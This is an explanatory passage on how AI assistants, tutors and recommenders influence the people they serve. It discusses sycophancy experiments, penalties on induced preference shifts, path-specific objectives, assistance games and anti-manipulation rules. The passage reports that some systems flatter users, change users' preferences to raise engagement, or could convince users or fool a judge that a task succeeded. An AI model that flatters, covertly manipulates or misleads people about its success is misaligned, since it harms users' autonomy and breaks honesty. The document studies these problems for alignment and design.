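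The second row is a problem for this explanation. Those users do not discount the flattery at all, yet the advice still brings them closer together because it contains enough real information to outweigh the flattery. So the narrower gap does not by itself show that people discounted the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's better evidence is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as they would if experience had taught them to discount. But the regular users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight.

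If people do learn to discount flattery from assistants, they are adjusting for the system's behaviour, as users of recommenders do when they allow for how the algorithm works. A sudden increase in sycophancy would then be more dangerous than a steady level, because users would still be correcting for the old level. The GPT-4o update was an increase of this kind, although many users noticed it within days.

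The experiment's conversations were short, and most of the decisions involved a few dollars or were hypothetical. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. Averages can also hide a susceptible minority. If 2% of the participants had each moved one standard deviation further in the direction they were leaning, the gap between the groups would have grown by only 0.04 standard deviations. This is about the size of the experiment's standard error, so the researchers could not have detected it in the average.

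## How an assistant should model the person it affects

An AI tutor that gives a student the answers can weaken her habit of trying, and she may well give it a thumbs-up for the help. But a tutor can't avoid influencing students, because its job is to change what they know. Its designers have to decide which of its effects on a student should count in its favour. They could penalise the tutor for changing the student, treat her as a partner whose goal the tutor has to learn, set rules for the tutor's conduct, or leave students to defend themselves.

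### An answer or a hint

The numbers in this example are invented. A student tells an AI tutor that she is stuck on a maths problem. She learns 1 point's worth of maths from a worked answer. From a hint, she learns 3 points' worth if she works through it and nothing if she doesn't. The hint is better when the chance that she works through it is above one third.

Suppose the tutor models the student's effort as random, with a 30% chance that she works through a hint regardless of what the tutor has done before. A hint is then worth 0.9 on average, so the tutor always gives the answer.

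Now suppose her effort depends on past help. She works through a hint 30% of the time if the tutor gave her the last answer, and 60% of the time if it gave her a hint. The first hint is still worth only 0.9 points, but each later one is worth 1.8. Two hints in a row teach her 2.7 points and two answers teach her 2, so a tutor that plans over two or more problems gives hints.

A model of students as strategic agents and a model of them as random noise can both fit the same records. If a tutor usually gives answers and only occasionally tries a single hint, both models can predict that students will work through 30% of its hints.

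The tutor could tell the student that it is giving hints to get her used to working things out. If her effort is random, telling her won't affect what she learns. If she is responsive, she may try harder because she agrees with the aim, or less hard because she resents it. Hints remain the better choice as long as she works through more than a third of them. If they worked only while she didn't know their purpose, the tutor would be relying on covert influence.

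### Penalising changes in the user

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. They assume that a user is noisily rational and that her reward is how much an item engages her, x_t · u_t, where x_t describes the item she picks at time t and u_t describes her preferences then. Using records of what users saw and chose, they trained a neural network to predict how users' preferences would change. They could then simulate the same users with a different recommender.

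To judge a change in preferences, they compare it with a baseline that they consider fairly safe. They use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, u_0, and the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, u_t^random. The penalised recommender maximises the sum over time of

x_t · u_t + ν₁ (x_t · u_0) + ν₂ (x_t · u_t^random)

An item that engages her only because the recommender has changed her scores well on the first term but badly on the other two. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, with each item scored by three sets of preferences:

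| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by changing users' preferences to ones that were easier to satisfy. The penalty prevented most of that change and reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers designed the simulated users so that changing their preferences would raise engagement, so the experiment does not show how much real recommenders gain by changing people.

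In practice, designers would have to rely on the network's predictions. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on choices simulated by the network, it ranked the results correctly. But it was least accurate about the unpenalised recommender, the one designers would most need to detect. It estimated that recommender's total score over the three measures at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right.

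The choice of baseline is as open to dispute here as in definitions of harm, where comparing people with their earlier selves makes even learning suspect. The random feed stands in for an unobservable ideal: a person with access to all content and full control over how her preferences develop. But a random feed still reflects whatever people have put in the catalogue. In the simulation, it also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. The researchers accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless ones. They combine the two baselines as a hedge.

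A language assistant has no obvious equivalent of a random feed, since random replies would be nonsense. Its designers could instead compare the user with how she would be with no assistant, a search engine, or a blander assistant. The experiments on flattery show how much this choice matters. Their results seemed to conflict mainly because they compared assistants with different alternatives.

Penalising the tutor for any change from the student's initial state would discourage it from increasing her effort, and even from teaching her maths. The designers would have to exempt the changes the tutor is meant to make.

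### Ignoring the gains from changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) also separates the effects a system may pursue from those it may not. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The proposed method removes any reward the system would gain through changes to the delicate part, rather than penalising those changes.

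An ordinary system picks the action a that maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where U is its total reward and Z_a is how the delicate part develops if it takes that action. Theirs maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where ā is a default action. The system plans as if the delicate part will develop as it would under the default, whatever the system does.

In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate and the default is that they stay put, the agent calculates that the short path will be blocked whatever it does, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, and its objective gives it no reason to help them out of the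 river.

The same approach would protect Bob, the imaginary user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If his preferences are delicate and the default is to leave him alone, showing him conspiracy content scores −100 at every step, so the system gains nothing by converting him, however far ahead it plans. But if Bob picks up conspiracy theories elsewhere, the system can still show him that content, because it starts from his present preferences.

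Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to earn readers' loyalty with good recommendations. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

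Removing the incentive to change a person is therefore enough only if actions that do not aim to change her are unlikely to harm her. The researchers call this stability and acknowledge that it is hard to prove. For example, the content that best fits someone's present views might also radicalise them. Similarly, if a user already likes praise, an assistant can earn a good rating by flattering her without changing her first, so this objective would not discourage flattery.

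The method also requires a good causal model. Over more than one step, designers generally cannot use experiments alone to measure the reward an action would have earned if it had affected everything except the user's beliefs. They also need a simulation or extra assumptions.

The tutor's designers also have to decide what to treat as delicate. If they include the student's willingness to work and make giving answers the default, the tutor values every hint as if she had a 30% chance of working through it. A hint is then worth 0.9 and an answer 1, so the tutor always gives answers, and the method has removed the main reason for giving hints, which is to build her willingness to work. If the designers treat only her opinion of the tutor as delicate, the tutor can still build up her effort but gains nothing by making her like it.

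### Learning the goal with the user

In an assistance game, the assistant shares the user's reward but has to work out what it is. Until recently, researchers had solved only small versions, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on a much larger version, in which it helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the person's blueprint, only the blocks and what the person does. With ten types of block and a grid of 1,100 positions, there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose a point for each wrong one.

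With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates many sequences of moves and picks an action that does well across them.

The assistant also needs a human model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using recordings of five people. Models that maximised reward, including one close to the noisily rational model, predicted people's actions badly and built too fast. Working alone for ten minutes, they finished at least 99% of the house, while real people finished 80%. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built only 41% of the house in that time, because its small mistakes accumulated.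 The best assistants came from training with models that combined imitation with planning, and the version the researchers chose built 75%.

Sixteen people then built the same house several times, with different help each time. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When AssistanceZero made the walls too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The study did not include an assistant trained on people's approval, the method developers usually use for language assistants.

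Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for conversation, in which messages would replace building actions and written task descriptions would replace blueprints. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the judge would know the real task, an assistant that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would still score badly. This would remove the incentive to mislead users that approval training creates, provided the assistant could not fool the judge as well.

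The simulated user is a weak point because language models are unusually cooperative when they play customers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) takes the more promising approach of training models on the user's side of real conversations. The models learn to open a conversation based on a general aim, respond to the assistant and decide when to stop.

A harder problem is that a user's goal may change when an assistant helps with it, whereas a blueprint does not. If the judge scores every conversation against the original description, the assistant has no incentive to talk the user into an easier goal, but it also has none to help her find a better one.

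An assistant that is unsure of the user's goal can ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant lists possible intentions, estimates how likely each is, and simulates how the user would answer a question. It asks only if the expected improvement in its help outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question.

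Suppose the tutor assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting to learn and 40% to the user just needing the result. A hint is worth 3 to a user who wants to learn and 0 to one who just needs the result, while an answer is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Without asking, the tutor's best choice is a hint, which has an expected value of 1.8. Asking first raises the expected value to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so a question is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.8.

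On simulated household cooking tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the assistant asked less and relied on their corrections. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested all this on simulated users, who had no reason to lie about what they wanted.

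### Rules on conduct

A rule can forbid certain kinds of influence without anyone having to work out how the user would have turned out otherwise. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for a piece of code does not have to learn to write it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the company's models from using psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts to steer users towards the models' own agenda. They also discouraged flattery and emotional reliance on the assistant.

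These are companies' own rules, but Article 5 of the EU AI Act is law, and its ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The article prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether the distortion is the system's objective or just its effect. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that distort behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

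Rules work best where a formula cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's and Diana's systems get identical scores, but a rule against misleading people would protect Bob and still let Diana's trainer give her the nudge to exercise that she welcomes when tired. People outside the company can also read the rules and check whether the assistant follows them.

However, writing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always follow it. Rules against manipulation also miss much of the influence that worries researchers, such as the personal judgements that Claude's users openly asked for and accepted. The EU ban requires significant harm, so it would rarely cover a tutor that slowly makes students dependent on answers. A regulator also has to establish what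 the person would otherwise have decided, which again requires choosing a baseline.

### Leaving the defence to users

People already try to train their recommenders, and Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they must look for this to work in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In the model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and learns what kind of user she is from whether she engages, so she can steer it by refusing items.

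One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn in by a favourite singer. Let r_b be her reward from calm music and r_a her smaller reward from the singer, who holds her attention longer. If too few other users share her tastes to change what the algorithm recommends by default, refusing the singer is worthwhile only if her horizon is longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

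Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. If she refuses the singer once, she loses 8 now and gains 2 at each later step, so she has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 steps ahead. She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she wants. A user who does not look far enough ahead accepts the tempting option, and the algorithm learns to keep offering it.

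A button for signalling disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose calm music holds her attention half as long as the singer does, and pressing the button reduces her utility by 1. She can now play the singer nearly half the time and still make her preference clear. Her immediate loss falls from 8 to about 5, and the horizon she needs from 5 steps to 3.5.

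Shirali also applies the model to chatbots, such as a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by affirming the user, who would make more progress without the affirmation. But the model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm has already learned their strategies. A user whom the chatbot has persuaded that affirmation is progress would have no reason to steer the chatbot away from it.

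Users can also misrepresent themselves to get more than the designers intended. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that pays people to travel in greener ways and offers more to those who need more persuading. A keen cyclist could pretend to prefer driving so that the regulator pays her to cycle.

If the regulator believes whatever she tells it, pretending is free. If it learns from her behaviour, she has to keep choosing to drive when she would rather cycle. Her advantage from pretending is the gain from higher payments minus this cost. Araldo and colleagues prove that in round t the gain is at most

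R √((t − 1) I / 2)

where R is how much more the highest payment is worth to her than the lowest, and I measures how much a single choice can reveal about which kind of traveller she is imitating. If C is the lowest cost of pretending in any round, honesty is sure to be the better policy while

t < 1 + (2/I)(C/R)²

For example, if C is half of R and I is 0.05, pretending does not help in the first ten rounds. It might help after that, though the formula does not show that it will. A regulator that has trouble telling people apart is also harder to fool, because each false choice changes its estimate only slightly.

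The researchers simulated this with three kinds of traveller based on records of real trips in London. The regulator offered nothing to those who already preferred cycling, £0.10 to those who preferred public transport and £0.90 to those who preferred driving. Pretending to be another kind of traveller left the cyclists worse off when the regulator learned from their choices, but better off when the regulator believed them at once. In the model, a pretender always imitates the same kind of traveller. Someone who drove only when it would most affect the regulator's estimate might do better.

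### When the student is only pretending to be lost

A student who tells a tutor she is lost is closer to the traveller whom the regulator simply believes, because she gives up almost nothing by saying so. Suppose she could work through a hint and learn 3 points' worth from it, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 2.5 points. The hint is then worth 0.5 points to her overall. An answer is worth 1 point and takes no effort, so she pretends to be lost to get the answer. A student who really is lost learns 1 point's worth from an answer and nothing from a hint.

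If the tutor accepts every student's claim to be lost, each of those students learns 1 point. If it gives them all hints instead, the pretenders work through the hints and learn 3 points, while the students who are really lost learn nothing. When half are pretending, hints produce an average of 1.5 points, so a tutor that cannot tell the two groups apart does better by giving everyone hints, even though this abandons the students who need the most help.

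The tutor could instead ask students to show where they got stuck before it gives an answer. Suppose the effort this takes counts as 0.2 for a student who really is lost, since she has already tried, and 0.7 for a pretender, who has to invent a convincing mistake. Pretending is then worth only 0.3 to the pretender, so she takes the hint. The lost students learn 1 point's worth and the others learn 3, for an average of 2. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) considers a similar problem in systems that make decisions about people, which should encourage real improvement without rewarding gaming.

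If the tutor announces that it will give the answer to anyone who says she is lost, more students will say so. Keeping the rule secret would probably only delay this, since students can discover it by trying. Announcing that students must show an attempt does not cause this problem, because knowing the rule does not make an attempt any easier to fake. Students who are really lost also learn what to bring. But the rule stops working if inventing a mistake takes less than 0.5 in effort, and a student with a second chatbot could get it to invent one in seconds.
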